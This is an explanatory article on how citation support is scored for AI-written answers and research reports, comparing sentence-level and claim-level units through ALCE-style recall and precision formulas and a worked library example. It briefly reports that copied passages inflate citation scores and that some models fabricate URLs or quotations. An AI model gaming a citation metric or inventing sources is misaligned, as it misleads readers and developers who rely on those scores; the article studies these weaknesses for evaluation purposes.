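# Checking Citations by Sentence or by Claim: Precision, Recall and Rewards for Research Agents

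## What is counted when a citation is checked?

Citation evaluation tests whether the sources cited in a machine-written text support what the text asserts. Researchers apply it to language models that answer questions with references and to research agents, which search the web on their own and write long reports on what they find. The two common scores are *citation recall*, the share of the text that its cited sources support, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that contribute something to the text they accompany. Both depend on the *unit*, the piece of text that receives one verdict. A metric may treat each sentence as a unit, or it may first have a model break the text into *claims*, single checkable assertions that are often smaller than a sentence. The choice can change an answer's score even when its wording and sources stay the same. It can also change how a model writes,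 since some developers now use citation scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to produce more of the kind that score well.

### Cited answers and research reports

A cited answer is ordinary prose with citation markers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person asking when the United States broke away from England. The answer has two markers for the declaration of independence in July 1776 and a third for the Treaty of Paris in September 1783. Each marker leads to a 100-word Wikipedia passage, a length Gao and colleagues chose partly because people can check it easily. Commercial systems mostly link to a whole web page, so a reader checking the citation must first find the relevant line.

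A research agent produces the same kind of text at greater length. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an open agent that works in a loop, choosing at each step to think, call a search tool, cite or answer. A tool call returns text that the agent may cite, and the loop ends when the agent writes its final answer. The resulting reports have headings, tables and links, as do the 360 reports that *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected from nine systems.

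They also have many citations. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) covers reports from Asta, a literature assistant made by the research institute Ai2. The reports ran from 1,500 to 4,000 words, and the median report had 78 in-text citations in one round of data collection and 74 in another. In *ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark built on academic survey topics, reports by OpenAI Deep Research averaged 88 statements with a citation and 39 without. For Gemini Deep Research, the averages were 96 and 50.

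A single sentence can show most of the difficulties in checking such a report. Suppose an agent writes, "The library opened in 1932 and holds 40,000 maps [1][2]." The sentence asserts the opening date (fact A) and the number of maps (fact B), and it cites two web pages.

### What counts as support

The usual definition of support comes from Rashkin and colleagues' framework, *attributable to identified sources* (AIS). A statement is supported if an ordinary listener would accept it with "according to the cited pages" put in front. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had human raters apply this test in the context of the question and the whole answer, so "it opened in 1932" can pass if the surrounding text makes clear which building "it" is. The evidence must come from the cited pages alone, even if a rater already knows when the building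 opened.

A cited page can be on the right topic and still not support the claim. Liu and colleagues reproduce an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope that says Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet. The citation leads to a NASA page about the first exoplanet that researchers confirmed with Webb. The wording is close, but confirming a planet is different from photographing one, and the citation received a rating of no support.

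Such mismatches are common in research reports too. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported the specific facts only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Some links fail because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of addresses were fabricated, and warns that support scores come out too high if the checker assumes every page exists.

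Support is a relation between a text and its source, and it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If page [1] gives 1932 as the opening year but the library opened in 1934, the citation supports a false statement. If the year is right but neither page mentions it, the statement is true but unsupported. Liu and colleagues call this the difference between verifiability and factuality. A citation lets readers look at the source and decide how far to trust it, which is useful even when nobody has established the truth.

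Citation support and factual accuracy need separate scores, because cited pages sometimes support false claims and sometimes fail to support true ones. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though most of the other topics in the experiment were not picked up. An answer that faithfully repeats such a page would pass a support check. The company Oumi found the reverse problem when it audited Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Oumi had one model judge whether each overview was correct and another judge whether the linked sources supported each sentence. According to The Decoder, 91% of the answers were correct after Google moved to its Gemini 3 model,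 but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers. With Gemini 2, accuracy was lower, but 37% of the correct answers lacked full support.

### Four steps from text to score

Citation metrics differ in detail, but they all split the text into units, attach citations to the units, judge whether the citations support them, and average the results. The choice made at each step can change the final score.

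The first step in checking citations is to divide the text into units. Liu and colleagues used sentences, as did Gao and colleagues for answers in prose. Liu and colleagues knew that a sentence may contain several claims, but they chose sentences because linguists have no clear definition of a claim, whereas two people who split a text into sentences will nearly always get the same result. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, instead uses a language model to extract discrete statements with the URLs cited for them, then merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same URL. The library sentence is one unit under the first method and would normally be two under the second.

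A second audit of AI Overviews illustrates how much the size of the unit can matter. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that the audit found one claim in nine lacked support from the cited sources. The 56% in the Oumi audit is much higher, but it counts whole answers, and an answer fails if any part of it fails. If each claim independently had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (8/9)⁷, or about 56%. The match depends on choosing seven claims, and the audits were separate, so this shows only that their results need not conflict, not that they agree.

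Next, the checker decides which citations belong to which unit. This is simple for the whole library sentence, since both markers sit inside it. If a model has split it into a claim about the date and a claim about the maps, the checker has to determine whether [1] goes with the first, the second or both, a step known as *claim mapping*. The position of a marker causes trouble for whole sentences as well. Liu and colleagues assign to a sentence only the markers within it. The program that Onweller and colleagues wrote also applies a marker at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, two of the sentences have no source under the first rule, while all three have one under the second.

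The third step is the verdict. An *entailment judge* is a model that reads a passage and a unit and decides whether the passage supports the unit. Gao and colleagues used a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Most newer work, including that of Onweller and colleagues, uses a general language model with written instructions. The judge may read all the pages cited for a unit together, as *pooled evidence*, or one at a time. It may also have only two verdicts. The factual check of Onweller and colleagues gives a zero whether the page contradicts the statement, does not address it, or leaves the judge uncertain, so the score hides a difference that a reader would probably care about.

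### Recall and precision

The last step is the average, and there are two because there are two things to count. Averaging over units gives citation recall:

citation recall = units that their cited passages support ÷ all units checked

Averaging over citations gives citation precision:

citation precision = citations that pass a test of usefulness ÷ all citations

The test of usefulness differs between metrics. In the simplest version a citation passes if it supports its unit without help from any other.

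Neither precision nor recall means much alone. Liu and colleagues imagine a response that cites every page on the internet after every statement. Its recall would be high, because the citations would almost certainly include the evidence, but its precision would be very low. A twenty-sentence answer with a single well-chosen citation would have perfect precision but a recall of 5% at best. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

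Citation recall and precision are easy to confuse with the older measures of the same names in information retrieval. In retrieval, recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of found documents that are relevant. *ReportBench* uses these older definitions to compare a report's reference list with one known to be good. OpenAI Deep Research had a recall of 3.3% and a precision of 38.5%. In the same evaluation, 79% of its cited statements agreed with their sources, which is much closer to what citation metrics measure.

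Research on factuality uses precision and recall in a third way. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), factual precision is the share of a text's claims that external evidence supports, and factual recall is the share of the important facts that the text covers. Factual precision is therefore the measure closest to citation recall, except that the evaluator retrieves the evidence and does not use the writer's own citations. Citation recall, unlike factual recall, does not measure coverage. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that factuality checks in general can identify unsupported statements but cannot penalise a report for knowledge it leaves out. A very short answer can therefore have perfect citation recall and still omit most of what the reader needed.

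### Where the two scores come from

Liu and colleagues defined citation recall and citation precision in 2023 for an audit of four search engines that wrote answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 trained raters judged the responses. Raters first removed sentences that assert nothing about the outside world, such as a chatbot's remarks about itself or a question to the user. All other sentences needed a source, even obvious ones like "The Pope is Catholic". Recall was the share of these sentences that their citations, taken together, fully supported. Raters also marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support. Precision was the share of citations that counted as supporting, which included all those with full support and, under certain conditions,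 those with partial support.

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied (precision). Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 58.7%, while YouChat, which often gave no citations, had a recall of 11.1%. These figures are now dated, but it is still interesting that the systems with more precise citations were rated less useful. The evidence is thin, with only four systems, but Liu and colleagues had a plausible explanation. Some systems copied or closely paraphrased the cited pages, and copied text is almost always supported, whether or not it answers the question.

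A rater needed about four minutes for each response with citations. That is acceptable for an audit but too slow for a metric that developers want to run after every change to a model. Gao and colleagues soon replaced the raters with an entailment judge and fixed formulas in a benchmark called ALCE, which kept the sentence as the unit of evaluation.

### Three versions of the library sentence

Whether a metric scores the library sentence sensibly depends on what the two pages contain. Three cases, all with the same sentence and markers, show most of the differences between metrics.

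| Case | Page [1] contains | Page [2] contains |
|---|---|---|
| Base | the date (A) | the number of maps (B) |
| Overlap | the date (A) | the date and the number of maps (A and B) |
| Partial | the date (A) | neither |

In the base case, the agent has combined two pages, and a reader needs both to check the sentence. In the overlap case, page [2] supports the whole sentence, and page [1] only confirms the date. In the partial case, the date has a source but the claim about 40,000 maps does not.

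## How does checking by whole sentence work?

The standard procedure for checking citations by sentence comes from ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), the benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Given a question and a large collection of text, a system must find relevant passages and write an answer that cites them. A program then splits the answer into sentences for the entailment judge.

### From an answer to a list of sentences

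Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, such as the one about when the United States broke away from England, and a full answer must cover more than one reading. ELI5 contains how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and QAMPARI contains questions whose answer is a list. The 100-word passages come from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for ASQA and QAMPARI, and from a much larger crawl of the web for ELI5.

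The program treats every sentence as needing a source, whatever it means, even a remark like "I'm happy to help", which the raters of Liu and colleagues set aside. Gao and colleagues accepted this because almost every sentence in the answers they looked at contained real information. They allowed at most three citations per sentence, since more usually did not help. The program also cuts an answer off at the first line break, because some models of the time wrote irrelevant text after it. This does little harm to a one-paragraph answer, but anyone checking a research report this way has to leave the step out.

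ALCE is the benchmark best known for checking whole sentences, but it checks the entries of a list separately. One QAMPARI question is which films have Gong Li in their cast. The sample answer lists five titles, each with its own citation, and ALCE judges each title separately. If the cited passages confirm four of the five, citation recall is 80%. If the model had put the same five titles in an ordinary sentence, and ALCE had treated it like any other prose, the whole sentence would fail and recall would be 0%. Checking list entries separately makes sense, but the choice of unit is a convention that neither the facts nor the sources require.

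### The judge and the two formulas

ALCE checks each sentence with TRUE, a natural language inference model with 11 billion parameters. The premise is the cited passages with their titles, joined together, and the hypothesis is the sentence. TRUE outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if not, with no intermediate score for a sentence that the passages partly support. Its input leaves out the question and the rest of the answer, so it has less context than a human rater for interpreting a sentence that begins with "It".

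Call the sentence s, its set of cited passages C, and the judge's output for any passages P and the sentence φ(P, s). Then:

recall(s) = 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The passages in C are pooled, so they only have to support the sentence together. An answer's recall is the average recall of its sentences.

For precision, ALCE looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation c is *irrelevant* if both of these conditions hold:

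(a) φ(c, s) = 0, meaning that the passage does not support the sentence on its own

(b) φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that the other passages support the sentence without it

Each citation then gets its own score:

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The precision of an answer is the average over all its citations, so a sentence with three citations has three times the weight of a sentence with one. *InsightRAG* (2026), which presents a system for writing scientific surveys, words what is in effect the same test more briefly, counting a citation if it supports its claim "independently or necessarily". A citation supports the sentence independently if ground (a) for excluding it does not apply, and is necessary if ground (b) does not apply.

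The condition that recall(s) = 1 is needed for sentences that the cited passages together do not support. If one passage is removed, the rest will not normally support the sentence either, so condition (b) is false and no citation can be irrelevant. Without the recall condition, three useless citations on such a sentence would therefore all count as precise instead of scoring 0. The rule can still wrongly penalise a citation that supports part of a sentence.

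### Scoring the library sentence

In the base case of the library example, page [1] contains the opening date and page [2] contains the number of maps. For simplicity, each page counts as a single passage.

| Passages in the premise | Does the judge find support for the whole sentence? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| [1] and [2] together | Yes, they contain the date and the number of maps | 1 |
| [1] alone | No, the number of maps is missing | 0 |
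| [2] alone | No, the date is missing | 0 |

The pooled passages support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Citation [1] does not support the sentence on its own, so condition (a) is true. But [2] does not support it alone either, so condition (b) is false and [1] is not irrelevant. The same reasoning holds for [2], so both citations have a precision of 1.

This is the desired result. A metric that required each page alone to support the whole sentence would have given both citations 0.

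The example needs three calls to the judge. A sentence with one citation needs only one call, because the pooled evidence and the single passage are the same. A sentence with three citations needs at most seven calls: one for all the passages together, three for the single passages and three for the remaining pairs.

### What the first scores looked like

Gao and colleagues' scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the measures behave. The table gives citation recall and precision, in percent, for three ways of using the early 2023 ChatGPT model.

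| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved passages in the prompt | 73.6 / 72.5 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 20.5 / 20.9 |
| The same, keeping the best of four answers | 84.8 / 81.6 | 69.3 / 67.8 | 21.2 / 21.4 |
| No passages in the prompt, citations added afterwards | 26.7 / 26.7 | 15.5 / 15.5 | 10.0 / 10.0 |

For the second row, Gao and colleagues had the model write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. They therefore used the same metric to choose the answers and to grade them. The gain on ASQA and ELI5 was large, but human raters found a smaller gain, although their judgments otherwise came close to ALCE's.

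For the third row, the model answered from memory, and a retrieval program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ELI5 these answers scored higher for correctness than the ones written from retrieved passages (18.6 against 12.0). Their citations were much worse, because the model often wrote true sentences that resembled no passage in the collection. Recall and precision are identical in this row because every sentence has exactly one citation. Each supported sentence therefore adds one success to both counts, and both counts have the same total.

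Recall and precision differ when sentences have several citations or none. On ASQA, GPT-4 with five passages had a recall of 68.5%, lower than ChatGPT's, but a precision of 75.6%, which was higher. Uncited sentences can produce this pattern because they lower recall but don't count toward precision.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a system could get a high score by copying. They answered each ASQA question with the top retrieved passage and cited that passage as the source. Recall and precision were both 99.4%, and both were 98.7% when they used only the passage's first two sentences. Citation scores are therefore easy to inflate, and ALCE relies on two other measures to detect this copying. *Fluency* measures how closely the answers resemble human writing, and *correctness* on ASQA is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

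| Answer to ASQA questions | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 |
| Top passage, copied whole | 20.8 | 35.1 |
| First two sentences of the top passage | 67.2 | 18.9 |

Copying the whole passage lowers correctness by only about five points, but it also gets a low fluency score, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the text being unnaturally long compared with a human answer. Copying two sentences gives normal fluency but less than half of ChatGPT's correctness. A developer who kept citation scores but dropped either fluency or correctness would therefore leave a way to cheat.

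### Why the sentence remains popular

A standard text-processing function can easily split an answer into sentences, with the same result every time. Citelab's code for ALCE-style scoring splits the answer, adds up the results for each sentence, then divides the recall total by the number of sentences and the precision total by the number of citations. This method doesn't need a second model to decide what the text asserts, so such a model's mistakes or updates can't change the score.

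Developers can also save on the judge by using an off-the-shelf natural language inference model. *SurGE* (2025), a benchmark for machine-written scientific surveys, uses one to check whether a citation supports the claim in its sentence. The model receives only the cited paper's title and abstract. This keeps the input short, but a detail that appears only in the body of the paper may look unsupported.

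Judging the whole sentence as written also preserves context that matters to the verdict. "The library opened in 1932, according to its founder" is a weaker statement than "The library opened in 1932", and a page that only reports the founder's recollection supports the first but not the second. A model that extracts a claim from the sentence might drop "according to its founder", and conditions and negations can get lost in the same way.

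Large evaluations still count sentences. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the TREC evaluations of search technology, and its 2025 scores for report generation include the raw counts. One system's reports had 872 sentences. Of these, 806 had or needed a citation, and 653 of those were correctly cited, which gives a sentence support of 81%. Of the reports' 1,256 citations, 1,034 (82%) were supporting. ALCE would have divided the 653 correctly cited sentences by all 872, giving 75%. Two scores may therefore not be comparable even if both count sentences.

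### Sentences under the name of claims

Many later papers say they check "claims" when they check sentences. Even in the Citelab code, the second input to the function that runs the entailment model is named "claim".

The clearest example is *AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a system for writing literature surveys. It applies ALCE's formulas to "a set of claims" extracted from the survey. The appendix defines a claim as a sentence with at least one citation, so extraction keeps the cited sentences and ignores the rest. Surveys of about 64,000 tokens had a recall of 82.3% and a precision of 77.4%, close to the 86.3% and 77.8% of surveys by human experts. These figures measure how well the cited sentences match their sources, and adding any number of uncited assertions to a survey would not change them.

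Wang and colleagues also read 100 of the unsupported sentences with their references. The survey extended a finding beyond what the source supports in 51 of them, used a citation that did not fit in 39, and misrepresented the source in 10. The formula gives each of these sentences a 0, regardless of the type of error.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, also defines citation recall and precision in terms of claims. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) repeats these definitions, with recall as the proportion of claims fully supported by their citations. In practice, each claim is a whole sentence, because the instructions tell the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to return a list of claims, "one for each sentence in the text". The judge reads the report with quotations from the cited papers. For each sentence, it lists the citations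 that support it and those that do not, and records whether the support is complete.

Two of the instructions change what a sentence verdict means. The judge skips high-level introductory sentences, and it may assume that neighbouring sentences share citations, as they often do in academic writing. Suppose the agent had split the base case into two sentences: "The library opened in 1932. The library holds 40,000 maps [1][2]." Under ALCE, the first sentence fails because it has no citation. The second passes, but [1] is now irrelevant because it does not mention the maps and [2] supports the sentence alone. Recall and precision both fall from 100% to 50%. If the judge lets the two sentences share their citations, as Bragg and colleagues instruct, both are fully supported.

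This is closer to how people read, but it gives up some of the sentence's main advantage, because the number of units now depends on which sentences a language model regards as introductory. Bragg and colleagues found that two versions of Gemini gave almost perfectly correlated overall scores when they judged the same systems. That suggests the two versions would rank systems similarly, but it doesn't show that they skipped the same sentences.

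The scoring also differs from ALCE's, although the metrics share names. A sentence receives 1 for recall if its citations fully support it and at least one of them has a supporting quotation. It receives 0.5 if the judge had only titles as evidence, and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 is for thin evidence, not partial support. For precision, a citation receives 1 if it supports at least part of the sentence, or 0.5 if it has no quotation. In the base case, with a quotation from page [1] but only a suitable title for page [2], recall would be 1 and precision 0.75.

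AstaBench then averages precision within each sentence, and then across sentences. If one sentence has a single good citation and another has three citations, one of them good, ALCE counts two good citations out of four, or 50%. AstaBench averages the two sentences' scores, 100% and 33%, to get 67%. A cluster of weak citations on one sentence therefore lowers precision less in AstaBench than in ALCE. The system under test supplies the quotations, and the metric does not check that they appear in the cited papers or that the papers exist. Bragg and colleagues discarded the quotations of systems that had no access to real literature, since those systems would probably have invented them.

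*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on writing the related-work section of a paper. Its version of recall, "claim coverage", also scores whole sentences. A sentence receives 1 if every claim in it is supported by sources cited in that sentence or within a set number of sentences before or after it. The paper description given to the system as its task also counts as a source for every sentence. Including more neighbouring sentences adds evidence, so it should only raise the score. Precision is less strict, since a citation passes if it supports at least one claim in its sentence.

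*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes the training of a research agent, uses "claim" to mean any stretch of text that the agent has marked with a citation, or any text outside such marks. A claim in this sense need not be a sentence or an extracted fact.

### The same formulas with smaller units

Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) present *Wyvern*, a group of cooperating agents that writes illustrated technical reports. They use ALCE's formulas for recall and precision almost symbol for symbol, again with "claims" in place of statements, but here the word has its ordinary meaning. A model breaks each paragraph of a report into atomic claims, each with a single piece of information, and every claim inherits all the references in its paragraph. Motetti and colleagues chose this unit to avoid cases in which the sources support only part of a sentence.

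The change has a large effect on precision, even in the base case. The library sentence becomes two claims, one about the date and one about the maps, and each keeps both citations, [1] and [2]. Both claims have full support, so recall is still 100%. Citation [1] fully supports the claim about the date and [2] does not mention the date, so [2] is irrelevant to that claim. For the same reason, [1] is irrelevant to the claim about the maps. Two of the four pairs of claim and citation pass, so with the same text, sources and formula, precision is 50%, compared with 100% when the whole sentence was the unit.

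Wyvern's own scores may reflect this. Its reports had a recall of 73.8% over all claims, and 94.6% when Motetti and colleagues left out paragraphs without citations. Precision was 75.5%. If the sources support nearly all the cited claims, unsupported claims can explain only a small part of the missing precision. Most of it must come from citations that the formula counts as irrelevant to a particular claim. Some of these may really be superfluous, but others probably support a different claim in the same paragraph.

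## How does checking by extracted claim work?

Wyvern splits the library sentence into sensible claims and loses precision only because it then assigns both citations to each claim. Checking by claim therefore involves two separate problems, extraction (working out what the text asserts) and claim mapping (deciding which citations belong to each claim). A metric can handle one well and the other badly, and the final score doesn't show which one failed.

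### Splitting text into claims

Some methods split a sentence by its grammar. A parser works out which words depend on which, and a program cuts the sentence along those connections. *ALiiCE* (2024), which evaluates citations in the middle of sentences, takes this approach. The claims contain only words from the original sentence, which keeps the program from inventing content but also from rephrasing the original.

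Most of the newer methods prompt a language model to list the claims. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, gives the model the whole report as context but asks for claims from only 20 sentences at a time. This saves money and helps counter models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long input. The model returns each claim with its position in the report and any citations that go with it, so this step also does a first round of mapping.

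The instructions in such a prompt determine which parts of a sentence's meaning the extracted claims keep. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of how models break claims down, requires simple declarative sentences that keep every name, date and number and add nothing new. The model must also keep reporting verbs, so "the founder claimed that the library opened in 1932" can't become "the library opened in 1932". But the model must split "A because B" into A and B, so "the library closed because the roof leaked" becomes two claims, that the library closed and that the roof leaked. A page could confirm both without connecting them, which would leave the causal link unchecked.

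The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) deals with this by requiring the model to identify the relationships between a sentence's parts before splitting it. A separate checklist tests whether the finished claims still express those relationships.

Even with fixed instructions, the number of extracted claims depends on the model. Human annotators found an average of 7.2 claims per paragraph in two of the reports that Han and colleagues collected. GPT-5-mini, which they chose for its low cost, extracted 5.2. GPT-5.2 extracted 7.1 when it received 20 sentences at a time and 7.9 when it received 10. GPT-5-mini's claims still covered about 91% of the annotators' claims, so it seems to have mostly combined assertions rather than missed them. But a score that divides by the number of claims still has a different denominator with each model.

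Dense technical prose yields many claims per sentence. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, divides model answers into segments that are mostly about a sentence long. The paper's 1,200 segments contained 4,986 claims, or just over four each, so the method gives about four verdicts where a sentence-based checker would give one.

### Making a claim stand alone

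A claim cut out of its paragraph may no longer make sense. Suppose a report introduces the Northgate map library and continues, "It opened in 1932 and holds 40,000 maps [1][2]." A judge given only the extracted claim "It opened in 1932" and a web page has no way to identify "it". *Decontextualisation* rewrites the claim so that it stands alone, here as "The Northgate map library opened in 1932". *DecMetrics* (2025), which proposes scores for the quality of extracted claims, describes two ways to do this. A coreference program can link each pronoun to the noun it stands for, or a language model can add the missing context.

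It is hard to add the right amount of context. With too little, as in "The library opened in 1932", a page about any library that opened that year would seem to support the claim. With too much, the claim might become "The Northgate map library, which holds 40,000 maps, opened in 1932", which recombines two facts that extraction had separated. Page [1] gives the date but not the number of maps, so a correct citation now fails.

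Methods differ in how much text they provide for the rewriting. Kartáč and colleagues give the model everything back to the last heading, while Han and colleagues give it the full report. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of rewriting a claim. This keeps ambiguous claims away from the judge, but if a metric drops those claims, vague writing goes unchecked.

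*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to split each sentence in 1,485 articles about people into two sets of claims. One set came from the sentence alone, and the other was rewritten to include context from the rest of the article, for example in place of pronouns. Annotators could see both versions when they judged support, so a clumsy rewrite was less likely to mislead them. After a pilot with human annotators, GPT-4o-mini also judged support, on a scale from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported).

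In the body of the articles, 26.5% of the claims scored zero or less against the cited sources that anyone can open online. But Walden and colleagues point out that writers often cite a source once for a whole paragraph, or group several citations on its last sentence. A claim can then look unsupported because its source is attached to a different sentence. Some of the 26.5% may come from how claims were matched to citations, not from poor sourcing in Wikipedia. However, the study covered only sentences with their own citation, and Walden and colleagues suspect that support would be lower across all the sentences that need one.

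### Cutting a sentence with a dependency tree

The method in *ALiiCE* lets the citations decide where to cut. It relies on a *dependency tree*, a diagram in which each word hangs from the word it depends on, with the main verb usually at the top. In "The library opened in 1932", the words "library" and "in" hang from "opened", and "1932" hangs from "in". The program handles a sentence as follows:

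1. It removes the citation markers and the punctuation and builds a tree from the remaining words.
2. It attaches each group of neighbouring markers, such as [1][2], to the closest word, preferably the one just before the group.
3. For each group, it cuts away the text that belongs to every other group. To find that text, it looks up the *lowest common ancestor* of the two words with citations, which is the lowest word in the tree from which both hang. One of the two words can itself be the ancestor.
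4. It turns what is left of the tree back into text, and this is the claim for that group.

The ancestor determines what the program cuts in step 3. If the ancestor is the current group's word, the program removes the other group's branch. If the ancestor is the other group's word, the program replaces that word with the current group's branch. If the ancestor is a third word, the cut depends on which group comes first in the sentence. For the earlier group, the program removes the later group's branch. For the later group, it replaces the ancestor and everything below it with the later group's branch. Further rules cover conjunctions and certain kinds of clause.

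In one worked example, an answer about a plane crash in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* says that the characters who die "are Dr. Lexie Grey [1][2] and Dr. Mark Sloan [3][4][5]". The parser makes "Sloan" a dependent of "Grey", so "Grey" is the lowest common ancestor. For [1][2], the program removes Sloan and gets a claim about Grey, with a stray "and" at the end. For [3][4][5], it replaces Grey with Sloan. Both claims keep the opening about the plane crash because the program changes only the part of the parse tree below the verb.

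The method works less well when two verbs share a subject. Suppose the agent had written, "The library opened in 1932 [1] and holds 40,000 maps [2]." The markers attach to "1932" and "maps", and their lowest common ancestor is the verb "opened". For [1], the program removes the second half and gets "The library opened in 1932". For [2], the published rules replace "opened" and everything below it, including the subject, which leaves "holds 40,000 maps". A judge might accept this fragment even if the cited page is about a different library. A prompted model would normally supply the subject.

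Parsing mistakes also occur, though when GPT-3.5 tidied up the claims, fewer than 1% of the verdicts changed.

#### Scoring the pieces

*ALiiCE* then scores each group of citations and its claim with nearly the same formulas that ALCE applies to a sentence, and with the same entailment judge, TRUE. The one difference is that *ALiiCE* first averages precision within each group. Since every claim starts from a group of citations, a sentence without citations produces no claim and does not count toward the score.

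The table compares the two methods on ASQA questions, using only answers with citations inside sentences. Each model received five passages. The scores are recall and precision percentages.

| Model | Whole sentence (ALCE) | One claim per citation group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.4 / 67.2 | 75.4 / 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 / 66.1 | 69.3 / 75.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.3 / 57.9 | 56.9 / 64.3 |

The fall in recall is a little surprising. A sentence with only one supported half gets no credit as a whole but half credit as two claims, so splitting should help it. A likely reason is that models sometimes put a citation marker next to the wrong half. Checking each claim against only its own passages catches that mistake, which goes unnoticed when all the sentence's passages are pooled. *ALiiCE* describes the difference as a "higher decision threshold", but both columns use the same judge with different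 input. Precision rises partly because a citation no longer looks superfluous just because another page supports the whole sentence.

Annotators who extracted claims by hand agreed fairly well with the method. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision on ASQA.

#### When all the citations stand at the end

In the base case, [1][2] is a single group at the end of the library sentence, attached to "maps". There is no other group whose text the program could cut away, so the sentence stays whole and both cited pages go to the judge together. Recall and precision are both 100%, the same as under ALCE. The method can't separate two assertions unless the writer has put a citation between them.

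Because of this limit, the claim-based method checked whole sentences for most answers in the study. The prompt asked the models to put citations directly after the facts they support and included examples, but only 7.5% of GPT-3.5's ASQA answers, 14.8% of GPT-4's and 30.2% of LLaMA-3-8B's had citations inside sentences.

*ALiiCE* also measures how far apart the citations are. For each sentence, it divides the standard deviation of the citations' positions, counted in words, by their mean position. It then averages the results over the answer. When the library sentence has [1] after "1932" and [2] after "maps", the citations are the sixth and eleventh items. Their mean position is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, which gives 0.29. If all the citations are together at the end, the value is 0.

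On ASQA with five passages, GPT-3.5 scored 0.10 and LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.44. LLaMA-3-8B spread its citations more widely, but its recall over all answers was lower, at 64.8% against 78.4% for GPT-3.5. This shows that placing citations inside sentences is different from placing them correctly. Both models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Matching citations to claims

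Research on fact-checking gives some evidence that mapping matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators highlighted the passages in news articles relevant to each claim, and a model then judged whether the original rumours were true or false. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to true and false rumours.

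| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The undivided rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The smaller claims, each with all the evidence, and their correct verdicts | 0.587 |
| The smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and their correct verdicts | 0.627 |
| The smaller claims, each with its own evidence, but no verdicts | 0.549 |

Splitting a rumour into smaller claims produced a statistically clear gain only when each claim came with its own evidence. The gain also depended on telling the model which of the smaller claims were true. Without that information, the model did slightly worse than on the undivided rumour. Citation metrics measure support rather than truth, and they usually don't combine their verdicts into one judgment on the whole sentence. The finding of Akhter and colleagues therefore applies only loosely to citation checking, as a warning that splitting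 a text does little good if every claim comes with the same evidence.

#### By position

A writer who puts citations inside a sentence has already done much of the work of matching citations to claims. Han and colleagues give their model the example "Most perovskites are unstable[1], but our new material is stable." The model should attach [1] to the claim about most perovskites and leave the claim about the new material without a citation. In *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, a model records the exact words each citation covers and any neighbouring sentences that rest on the same source.

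Kartáč and colleagues use a simpler rule that a short program can apply. A segment runs from the previous citation or blank line to the next citation, and every claim in it gets all the citations at the end of the segment. Two uncited sentences followed by a cited one can therefore form a single segment.

Position is a much weaker guide to which claim a citation supports when the citations are grouped at the end. A rule that assigns each citation only to the claim just before it would assign both [1] and [2] to the number of maps and leave the opening date without a source.

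#### All citations to every claim

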